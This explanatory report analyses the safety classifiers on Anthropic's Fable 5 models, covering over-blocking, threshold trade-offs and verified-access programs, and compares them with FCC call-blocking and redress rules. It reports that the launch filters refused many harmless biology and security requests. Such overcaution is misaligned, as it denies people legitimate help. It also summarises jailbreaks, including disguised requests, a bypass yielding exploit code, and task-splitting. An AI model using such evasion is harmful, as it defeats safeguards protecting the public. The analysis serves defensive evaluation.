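Anthropic could have held Fable back until the filters were more precise, which it thought would have taken weeks or months. The case for not waiting is fairly strong. People whose questions triggered the filters got an answer from Opus 4.8, the model they would have been using anyway if Anthropic had delayed Fable, and everyone else got answers from a better model. The case is weaker for someone whose long task stops halfway through, and it gets weaker the longer a broad filter stays in place. The first large correction to the biology filter came on 6 August, 58 days after launch.

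### What the launch filter caught

The launch figure of fewer than 5% is the share of sessions with a fallback, warranted or not, across all uses of the model. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistakenly called it a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The same practitioner saw significantly more fallbacks when testing legitimate security prompts. Terms from routine defensive work often triggered them, including "CVE", the standard label for a publicly catalogued software flaw.

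Independent tests show that the filter affected some benchmarks much more than others. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused and once with every refusal marked wrong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Marking a refusal wrong lowers the score only where Opus had the right answer, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA questions. Because these are exam questions, practically all of those refusals were false blocks.

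The article also gives a rough idea of how much a fallback reduces performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

Elementary questions fell back as well. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still judged Fable the best model available. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that the blocking became a running joke, and quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Jokes are poor evidence of how often questions were blocked, but Anthropic said in August that it had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The model's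 own caution was probably not the main problem, since Anthropic's tests had found that it very rarely over-refused on sensitive subjects.

### The safety margin

Anthropic made the cybersecurity filter stricter before it narrowed any filters. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to a US export order and a suspension of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

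Anthropic had also found that every weaker model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If we count only the harm that a block prevents, this bypass justified few extra false blocks. A better argument for the change is that a trick that works on a mild request might later work on a much more harmful one.

Anthropic places the bypass inside what it calls the safety margin, a band of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless, because they don't look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, partly to catch harmful requests whose risk the classifier underestimates and partly to stop weak jailbreaks.

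A lower blocking threshold leaves a margin for jailbreaks that reduce a request's score. In an invented example, a plain request for an exploit scores 0.95 and a disguise lowers the score to 0.65. The disguised request gets past a threshold of 0.8 but not a threshold of 0.5, which the attacker can get past only with a disguise that takes off more than 0.45. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, whether or not anyone is attacking.

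### The August biology update

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then created new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm.

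After the update, Anthropic expected Fable 5 to fall back far less often on questions about lab results, symptoms and classroom biology, and to help health professionals more with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic found this boundary hard to draw. It noted that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

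In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new classifier caught everything it was meant to catch, at least 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The launch filter's precision in biology would then be at most about 15%, even if every block on virology or toxicology counts as correct.

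Total fallbacks, on all subjects, fell by about 67%, 55%, 17% and 7%, depending on the product. Most of the spread probably comes from differences in biology's share of each product's fallbacks. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% everywhere and other fallbacks didn't change, biology made up about 79%, 65%, 20% and 8% of the old fallbacks on the four products. People ask a general chat app about their health, whereas a coding tool would mostly set off the cybersecurity filter, which this update didn't change.

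Later descriptions of the 85% reduction vary. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, also from September, makes a narrower claim than the one in August, saying that the biology filter fires 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the 85% applies only to those requests, total biology fallbacks fell by less, because professional research still triggers the filter. The 15% ceiling on precision then no longer follows.

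### Three reasons a filter may block less

The number of blocks can fall because the classifier has improved, the company has moved the threshold, or the company has changed its definition of what to allow. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen to 1,000 blocks by a cybersecurity filter in each case.

| Change | Exploit requests blocked | Vulnerability searches blocked | Ordinary coding requests blocked | Total |
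|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 380 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Better classifier | 20 | 380 | 220 | 620 |
| Higher threshold | 14 | 236 | 370 | 620 |
| Vulnerability searches allowed | 20 | 0 | 600 | 620 |

The company could announce "38% fewer blocks" after any of these changes. The better classifier lets through 380 more ordinary coding requests and no more exploit requests. The higher threshold lets through six more exploit requests. Allowing vulnerability searches doesn't unblock any ordinary coding requests, and its effect on harm depends on how many of the searchers want to fix the flaws they find.

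Changing the definition also changes what counts as an error. While a company forbids searching for software vulnerabilities, it can record blocking such a search as correct, even if the person was checking their own software. Once the company permits these searches, the same block is a false positive. Debt collectors and phone carriers similarly disagreed over whether blocking a lawful but unwanted call was a mistake.

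The August update seems to have involved more than one of these changes. Anthropic credits a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving to allow more of the requests in the safety margin. Since the company had deliberately blocked nearly all of biology, a good part of the 85% presumably came from its decision to stop doing so.

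### Fable 5.1 and a changed definition

Anthropic openly changed the cybersecurity definition when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The model could now search source code for vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. Searching compiled programs still caused a fallback, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weak points, also still caused a fallback.

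Anthropic's announcement reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and, elsewhere, about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks, and lifting a ban removes interventions that were correct under the old rules. The second figure is also relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean the stricter classifier introduced in July. If so, part of the improvement just reversed that tightening.

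There is reasonable evidence that the classifier improved too. For its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1, Anthropic took security-related traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out purely defensive sessions, including secure coding and patching known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Permission to search for new vulnerabilities probably doesn't explain all of the drop from Fable 5.

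The tests for missed harm were also fairly reassuring. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples they flagged. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that attempted tasks such as building ransomware. It could call the model up to 400 times and go back and try again after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. Raising the threshold alone would probably have made at least one of these results worse. But the first test can't measure small differences between filters that are at or near the maximum score.

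A more accurate classifier may not stop attackers who split a harmful task into requests that are each allowed, and allowing more activities gives them more requests to combine. In outside testing, Trajectory Labs made over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into separate defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as requests for a fix and for a test to verify it.

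The remaining filters still hindered ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so fallbacks to weaker models probably account for much of the gap, though some of it may be chance.

Anthropic has also tried controlling what users receive instead of what they may ask. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when people can get only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert, than when they can steer the model directly. This approach relies less on guessing users' intentions. However, a patch can still show an attacker where the flaw was, and the approach doesn't help defenders who need to converse with the model.

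### Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on three Anthropic products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1, since 55% is three times as close to 60% as to 40%.

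Taken at face value, two successive reductions of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, and reductions of 85% and then 40% would leave 9% of the original biology blocks. These figures are rough, because the percentages come from different mixes of products and don't all measure the same thing.

It is harder to tell which of the three causes applied in November. Penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research still triggered a fallback, so the definition of what to allow had apparently not changed much. Anthropic also said the safeguards were as robust as before, which would fit a better classifier but doesn't rule out a higher threshold, because Anthropic uses "robust" to mean resistant to deliberate attempts to get around the filter. A higher threshold could let through harmful requests in plain words that score just below it, and those wouldn't count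 as jailbreaks.

The model behind the filter was also getting stronger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a biological-risk exercise from Anthropic's system card in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz called the improvement modest and agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 remained below the company's next threshold for biological risk. Even so, a harmful request that gets past the filter does more harm when the model gives better help, so a filter that catches the same share of these requests protects people a little less with each release.

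### What the percentages leave out

A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of harmless security sessions to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%. A security team would find a 4% rate a daily nuisance but might barely notice 0.4%. The only absolute figure from this period, the launch rate of under 5%, covers all subjects and includes both correct and incorrect fallbacks, so nobody outside the company can convert the later percentages into false-block rates.

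Anthropic has evidently estimated those rates. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests even when it blocks them before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges for blocked requests in biology and two other categories because their false-positive rates were the lowest as of September 2026, though the page doesn't give the rates. A student may therefore be charged for a harmless biology question that was wrongly blocked, although Anthropic doesn't charge for blocked security questions.

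Counting fallbacks also misses some of the damage, because one fallback may affect a single answer or a whole afternoon's work. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, and switching back can trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback.

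The meaning of "false positive" also varies between documents. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines it as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question is not an error, because Anthropic intends to block virology. The August post counts very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives, even though Anthropic blocks those deliberately too. A count of all the harmless requests that the filter blocks would include both, and would be higher than the company's.

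Missed harms are even harder to count, but they can be estimated. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic tool that asks Claude to assess each conversation just after it has replied. At a 1% false positive rate, the tool caught 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those marked as high priority. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so these are rates of agreement more than true catch rates. Since June, the tool has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, though that misuse may not have involved biology or cyberattacks.

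Google DeepMind gave more detail about its cybersecurity probe for Gemini, reporting separately how often the probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions and how often it missed harmful prompts. If a later version halved the false flags without missing more harmful prompts on the same tests, readers would know that Google had improved the classifier rather than just raised its threshold.

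## Callers who must not be blocked and users who get looser filters

Filters based on calling patterns or wording will sometimes block callers or users with urgent, legitimate business. One remedy is to consider who they are. Telephone rules protect emergency calls this way, and AI companies have begun to loosen their filters for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. In both cases, dishonest people may try to qualify for the exemption.

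### Calls to and from 911

Under the FCC's July 2020 order, a carrier should never block a call to 911 unless it "knows without a doubt" that the call is unlawful. Some illegal calls will get through, but the FCC thought 911 centres were best equipped to handle them. Carriers must make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid blocking calls from 911 centres and government emergency numbers.

The rule on calls to 911 can be nearly absolute because it depends on the number dialled. Dialling 911 reaches 911 whatever number the caller displays, so a scammer can't use the exemption to reach anyone else. But a carrier recognises a call from a 911 centre mainly by the displayed number, which a scammer can fake. A complete ban on blocking those numbers would also protect scam calls that fake them. T-Mobile avoids this problem by pausing blocking on a phone that has just dialled 911, which lets the callback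 through without relying on the displayed number.

### The protected list that the FCC rejected

Banks, dentists and others wanted the FCC to go further and create a general list of numbers that carriers could never block, known as the Critical Calls List. They had a reasonable case, because correcting an error later doesn't help someone who has already missed a fraud alert. Banks also complained that blocks came back after carriers had removed them. A single list would have protected their numbers with every carrier at once. The duty to make reasonable efforts covers only emergency calls, so it doesn't help a hospital or a pharmacy.

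In July 2020, the FCC declined to create a list of numbers that carriers must not block. Most of the comments it received opposed the idea, and it concluded that a list would probably do more harm than good, partly because of the risk of abuse. A number that carriers can't block is very useful to a robocaller. Suppose a hospital makes 2,000 calls a day from a listed number, and a robocaller displays the same number on 198,000 calls. Then 99% of the calls showing that number are fake, and carriers have to deliver all of them. The robocaller needs only one such number, and a published list would supply thousands. Publishing a do-not-originate list is much safer, because carriers block any call that displays a number on it.

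Deciding who belonged on the list would also have been hard. A bank may use the same number for fraud alerts and calls about overdue loans, and almost any industry can name some calls that people badly need.

One compromise is to protect a listed number only when the carrier can authenticate the caller ID. That would stop the easiest fakes, but few calls between carriers were authenticated in 2020. The FCC left open the possibility of a list if circumstances changed. The case for one is probably stronger now, although fewer than half of calls carry the highest grade of authentication. Meanwhile, a carrier can keep its own private white list, as one did for a credit union. Scammers can't easily learn which numbers are on a private list, but a caller has to ask each carrier separately.

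### What a signed caller ID proves

STIR/SHAKEN, the caller ID authentication system, works like this:

1. The originating carrier considers what it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses full, partial or gateway attestation.
2. It creates a short digital record containing the calling number, the number called, the time, the attestation level and a code that helps investigators trace the call. It signs the record with a private key.
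3. The record travels with the call, as long as every carrier on the route has equipment that can pass it on.
4. The terminating carrier fetches the originating carrier's public certificate, checks the signature and confirms that the record matches the call.

If someone changes the displayed number along the way or copies an old record onto a new call, the check fails. The attestation level depends on the number as well as the customer. For example, a pharmacy might get only partial attestation from its carrier if it displays a number from another carrier.

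In the signature, the originating carrier makes a statement about the customer and the number, but not about the purpose of the call. A fraudster can therefore get full attestation by renting a number, and a careless carrier can sign for customers it never checked. TNS and Hiya estimates suggest that calls that pass verification are unwanted about as often as calls in general are spam or fraud. The two companies count differently, but a valid signature is evidently little help in telling honest callers from dishonest ones.

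To qualify for the FCC's safe harbour for score-based blocking, a carrier must use authentication information wherever it is available, but a signature or the lack of one isn't enough to justify a block. The safe harbour also covers blocking calls without signatures, because the FCC reasoned that robocallers might otherwise deliberately route calls through older networks that can't carry signatures.

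### Verified access for security work

In 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its weapons classifiers after vetting them by hand. It checked whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected their information.

A broader program for security professionals followed in April 2026. Anthropic divided it into three tiers in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, and lists the conditions for each tier on a help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

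| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main checks | Identity, type of work, basic account security | Also evidence of skill or accreditation, staff background checks, stricter account security | Also authority to test such systems, with a review involving the US government |
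| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities, and approval doesn't loosen the biology filters.

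A security firm needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of customers. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate Claude and review what the customer receives. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, because that would give the firm's access to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April 2026 the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

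### Verified access for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved researchers use Claude Mythos with filters designed for professional research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and in September access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of US organisations. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page on the current model, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply.

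OpenAI also offers access to biology researchers through their organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching. The organisation must also name someone to watch for misuse by insiders, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects any. According to OpenAI's undated page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved users at selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons.

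*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes a more general system for specialised AI tools that make biological predictions or designs. How strict the checks are depends on how dangerous the tool is and whether users can download it or only reach it through the developer's servers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
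|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identified users who also have a reason to use it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
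| 4 (high) | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users who also have a reason to use it |

A developer might check a work email address to confirm a user's affiliation. Confirming the user's reason for using the tool takes stronger checks, such as an identity document and publications, and confirming a project might require grant papers or a conversation with a colleague. The rules are looser for a tool that runs on the developer's servers than for a model that people download, because the developer can monitor use and keep safeguards in place on its servers, while nobody can recall a downloaded model.

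Carter and Butchello based the framework on six case studies, interviews with 15 people, an expert workshop and the practices of companies that sell synthetic DNA. It is a sensible summary of expert opinion, but it does not measure how many dishonest applicants these checks would stop.

### How verification changes the odds

In the odds formula, verification changes the odds that a request is harmful before the filter flags anything. Suppose an AI company receives 100,000 requests for help with software exploits, 100 of them harmful. Users who pass an identity and purpose check send 60% of the harmless requests but only 2% of the harmful ones. The last column of the table assumes a filter whose flags have a likelihood ratio of 250. All these figures are invented.

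| Group | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Odds of harm | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99,900 | 100 | 1 to 999 | 20% |
| Verified | 59,940 | 2 | 1 to 29,970 | 0.8% |
| Unverified | 39,960 | 98 | 1 to 408 | 38% |

Passing the check cuts the odds of harm by a factor of 30, because its likelihood ratio is 2% ÷ 60%, or one-thirtieth. A flag on the same words is almost certainly wrong for a verified user but has a fair chance of being right for an unverified one.

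Now suppose that a miss is as bad as 2,000 false blocks and, for simplicity, that the company must either block or answer everyone in a group. Without verification, blocking everyone causes 99,900 false blocks, while answering everyone does as much harm as 200,000. With verification, the company can answer the verified group and block the rest, which causes 39,960 false blocks and two misses, equivalent to about 44,000 false blocks. That is less than half the harm of blocking everyone, with no improvement in the classifier.

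This may overstate the benefit of verification, because an attacker who gets verified is probably more capable than most. If each miss in the verified group did more than about 15 times the assumed harm, the company should block that group as well. Loosening the filter for verified users is therefore safer than removing it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some blocks for everyone they approve.

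### People who can't get verified

In the example, the odds of harm are more than twice as high among unverified users as among all users. As more professionals join a program, the company has a stronger statistical reason to be strict with everyone else, including honest people who can't qualify.

Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for Defense Access, but not for the tier that allows penetration testing and exploit development. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates and a business registration at least a year old, so a skilled consultant who works alone can't meet those conditions.

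Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards well-resourced, established institutions and against newer and poorer organisations, particularly those in the Global South. The framework suggests accepting a reasonable explanation from people who lack the usual credentials, and one interviewee wanted people rather than automated checks to assess the evidence. That would be fairer, but a dishonest applicant can also write a reasonable explanation. Access through a developer's servers somewhat reduces this conflict between fairness and security, because the developer can accept weaker evidence at first and watch what the user does.

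Foreign researchers may face barriers unrelated to their record. The first release of Mythos 5.1 was limited to US organisations, so foreign researchers were excluded whatever their qualifications. Carter and Butchello also note that some international users might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government.

The FCC set a good precedent for AI companies when it refused to let carriers block a call just because it lacked a signature. Many honest callers used carriers with older equipment, just as many honest researchers have no institutional affiliation. An AI company can reasonably give verified users looser filters, but it shouldn't treat a lack of verification as strong evidence of bad intent.

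### Delay and privacy

A two-day target for Defense Access is reasonable for planned work but slow for a hospital that needs to analyse malware during an attack. Approval can be faster. The researcher who writes AppSec Santa describes a block in the morning and approval the same afternoon. Applicants for a higher tier can also use a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it. Organisations can avoid the delay by applying before an emergency, but small ones are probably the least likely to do so.

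LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for Claude without its filters, though some filters remain. Participants give up some privacy. They must let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organisation already has an exemption, and by default people may review conversations that Anthropic's automated systems flag. Those conversations may describe unfixed security flaws, so stored copies would be valuable to a thief.

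Most users of Anthropic's strongest models already accept 30 days of data retention. Verification also links their requests to a confirmed identity. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves because they feared losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests. A company could reduce this risk by storing identity documents separately from conversations and deleting them after the check, but it would still need some way to link users to their conversations to investigate misuse.

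### Stolen and misused access

Verified accounts attract attackers for the same reason that protected phone numbers would. In the example, if stolen accounts and dishonest insiders raised the verified group's share of harmful requests from 2% to about 30%, verification would no longer reduce total harm. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked users who hid their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

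An account is harder to fake than a displayed phone number, but it can still be stolen. To guard against theft, Anthropic requires Defense Access users to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. If keys are replaced weekly, one stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, long enough to do damage. On 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for this tier and start requiring login methods that resist phishing.

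These measures offer little protection against an approved user who turns dishonest, or a dishonest colleague who shares the approval. On Claude's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. The higher tiers limit the number of users and require background checks, but organisations vouch for many of these controls themselves.

Anthropic can see how a verified account behaves and can narrow or withdraw its access at any time. A carrier bound by a fixed list of protected numbers would have had to connect 198,000 suspicious calls from the hospital's number even if it had noticed them.

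## Telling people they were blocked, and correcting the error

Checking people's identity in advance prevents some false blocks. The rest can be corrected only if the caller or user finds out about them. In 2019 a credit union had to work out from three months of busy signals that carriers were blocking its calls. The FCC has since required carriers to send callers a clearer signal and deal with their complaints, but these rules don't cover every error.

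### The signal a blocked caller receives

Suppose an analytics engine wrongly flags a pharmacy's prescription reminders as illegal robocalls, and the recipients' carrier blocks them. The carrier sends a numeric code back along the route to the pharmacy's dialling system, much as a web server returns "404" when it can't find a page. Internet-based phone networks use codes from the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), the standard for setting up and ending calls. Older networks use a separate set, called ISUP codes.

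| Code | Meaning | What the pharmacy can learn from it | Use for score-based blocks since 25 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP 603 | "Decline" | Nothing about who or what stopped the call | Banned, except where a carrier can't tell which code applies |
| SIP 607 | The recipient doesn't want the call | That the recipient's own choice stopped it | Banned |
| SIP 608 | An intermediary, such as an analytics engine, rejected the call | That analytics stopped it and, if the carrier attaches the details, who did so and how to complain | Banned |
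| SIP 603+ | "Network Blocked" | That analytics stopped it, who did so and how to reach them | Required |
| ISUP 21 | Rejected, for any of several reasons | That a block is possible | Required on older networks |

According to Bandwidth's *SIP 603+ FAQ*, a help page from a carrier that serves business callers, a 603+ message identifies whoever blocked the call and gives at least one way to contact them. That can be a web page, a phone number or an email address.

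### Five years of argument over a code

In December 2020, the FCC told carriers to start using codes 607 and 608 by January 2022. The carriers' trade association asked it to reconsider, and in 2021 the FCC let carriers use plain 603 for the time being. Their equipment already handled 603, but a pharmacy that received it couldn't tell a block from a customer pressing "decline". Industry standards bodies published 603+ in August 2022, and companies argued over whether 603+ or 608 should become the only code.

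Most carriers wanted 603+ because it extended a code they already used. 608 puts the contact details in an optional attachment called a jCard, which some companies said would take years to introduce. The few carriers that used 608 left the attachment out, so callers learned that analytics had blocked a call but not whose analytics. Supporters of 608 included NORC, which runs the federal immunization survey, and several internet-calling companies. They argued that software can recognise a separate number more easily than extra text added to a number that already means something else. Callers were divided, and a group led by the American Bankers Association preferred 603+.

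In February 2025, the FCC chose 603+ as the only code for score-based blocks on internet-based networks. It reasoned that callers could update their software to read the words "Network Blocked", and would have had to update it to read the jCard anyway. The bankers' group and others asked for a six-month deadline, but the FCC allowed a year because it thought many carriers couldn't move faster. The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group that had wanted 608, wrote in *The FCC Requires Blocking Notification Using SIP Code 603+* that the issue was "finally resolved". According to its *SIP 603+ rollout*, Bandwidth began passing the new code to its customers in stages from 3 March 2026.

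The FCC's choice looks right, because callers benefit more from knowing whom to contact than from receiving a particular code. TCN, a company that had favoured code 608, told the FCC that diagnosing one wrong block and opening a ticket with the right carrier took 10 to 20 hours. A message that names the blocker should save much of that time.

If the message crosses an older network, though, the new 603+ code becomes ISUP 21, and the contact details are presumably lost. When the message returns to an internet-based network, the next carrier may not know whether to send 603 or 603+. The pharmacy also needs equipment that can read the text. The FCC expects most high-volume callers to upgrade, but a single school or clinic may never do so.

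Carriers don't have to send the 603+ code when they block a call because its number is on a do-not-originate list. This exemption is based on the assumption that lawful callers don't display invalid numbers, but TNS had found emergency centres doing so by mistake. A centre whose calls are blocked this way has no right to a 603+ message, even though it may badly need one.

TransNexus' *SIP 603+ blocking notification* points out that a carrier can also avoid the notice duty by no longer blocking calls based on analytics, but that more illegal calls would then reach customers. TransNexus has a reason to stress this drawback because it sells blocking software, but the drawback is real.

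### What carriers owe callers and customers

Once the pharmacy knows who blocked its calls, it can complain. A carrier that blocks calls must publish a single contact for disputes on its website, and it can't charge for investigating a complaint made in good faith. The FCC's December 2020 order added a duty to send a status update within 24 hours. If the pharmacy makes a credible claim and the carrier agrees that the block was wrong, the carrier must promptly unblock the number and leave it unblocked unless circumstances change.

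The carrier is therefore judging its own decision, and it only has to do so within a reasonable time. Banks, credit unions and other callers wanted disputes settled within 24 hours. The FCC thought a strict deadline might be too hard for small carriers to meet and might leave their customers without blocking. In its first update, the carrier may say only that it is still investigating, while the reminders keep failing. A caller who can't resolve the dispute with the carrier can file a complaint or petition with the FCC, which declined to create a faster process for these disputes.

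A carrier still has these duties when an analytics engine does its blocking. But it isn't responsible for an app that a customer chose to install, so the pharmacy would have to take that problem to the app's maker.

A carrier must also give any customer who asks a list of the calls it has blocked to their number over the past 28 days, with the date, time and calling number of each. It has three business days to provide the list and can't charge extra for it. One small carrier estimated that compiling a list would take an employee two hours.

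This helps only parents who already suspect that they are missing calls from school, since others have no reason to ask. The list gives phone numbers without names. It also leaves out calls that the carrier blocked for all customers because they matched a pattern that was highly likely to be illegal. The FCC saw little value in listing those calls, since customers can't opt out of that blocking. But a customer who spotted the school's number could tell the school or the carrier. Without the listing, someone else has to notice the error. The carrier must have human staff oversee this blocking, and must stop blocking the calls once it knows they are probably lawful.

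### Wrong labels

These duties don't cover calls that ring with a label such as "Scam Likely". In 2020 the FCC declined to extend them to labels, because the recipient can still answer and the caller can usually leave a voicemail. It also agreed with commenters that callers and recipients often disagree about what counts as a wrong label. People ignore many unlabelled calls too. The FCC cited a survey of 520 Americans in which 97% said they rejected or ignored calls from businesses or unknown numbers.

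The point about voicemail is reasonable, but it is much weaker for an alarm company deciding whether to send help. In the experiment by Munyaka and colleagues, labels also made people much less likely to answer. A labelled caller may find the problem harder to discover than a blocked one. The network sends no code to show that a label appeared, so the pharmacy sees only that fewer people are answering.

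These rules give a carrier some reason to label a doubtful call instead of blocking it, because a carrier that labels a call doesn't have to notify the caller or hear a complaint. Labeling may often be better for the recipient, but it makes mistakes harder to find. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) includes a warning that spam labels "could be misleading or confusing to consumers". Its proposed rules would not change the duties on blocking complaints and would add none for labels.

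### The industry's voluntary targets

Federal Trade Commission staff urged companies to go further than the FCC's rules. They suggested explaining clearly which types of call a service blocks, using plain and specific labels, and naming a contact for errors, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Provides Comment to FCC Encouraging Providers of Call-Blocking Services*.

Carriers and analytics companies have since agreed on voluntary standards that cover labels as well as blocks. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026), published by the carriers' trade association in April, sets a target of two business days for deciding an ordinary complaint and one business day for complaints about critical calls, such as fraud alerts, extreme weather warnings and urgent notices from medical providers. Participating companies commit to meeting these targets for at least 95% of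 qualifying requests. They should not charge a fee, make the caller create an account or register its numbers, or use the complaint to sell the caller other services.

For the pharmacy, a likely answer within two days is much better than one within "a reasonable time". A label that appears on Friday evening could still last until Monday or Tuesday, because weekends don't count. The 95% target applies only to complaints that qualify, and an answer can take longer if the company asks for more information. The document also doesn't require anyone to publish how often they meet the targets.

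### What callers say still fails

The pharmacy may have to complain several times about the same number, because carriers use different analytics engines and one company's correction doesn't bind the others. NORC couldn't find anyone to correct its labels. USTelecom now has a web page that directs callers to the right contact, and 603+ identifies whoever blocked a call, but callers may still have to complain to each company separately. 603+ also doesn't help with labels.

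Blocks and labels can also return after a company removes them, as banks have complained. Under USTelecom's standards, a company may put a time limit on a correction, after which its normal scoring resumes. It may also restore a block or label if new evidence of bad calls appears. Both rules are reasonable because numbers change hands, and a scammer who bought an old pharmacy number could exploit a permanent exemption.

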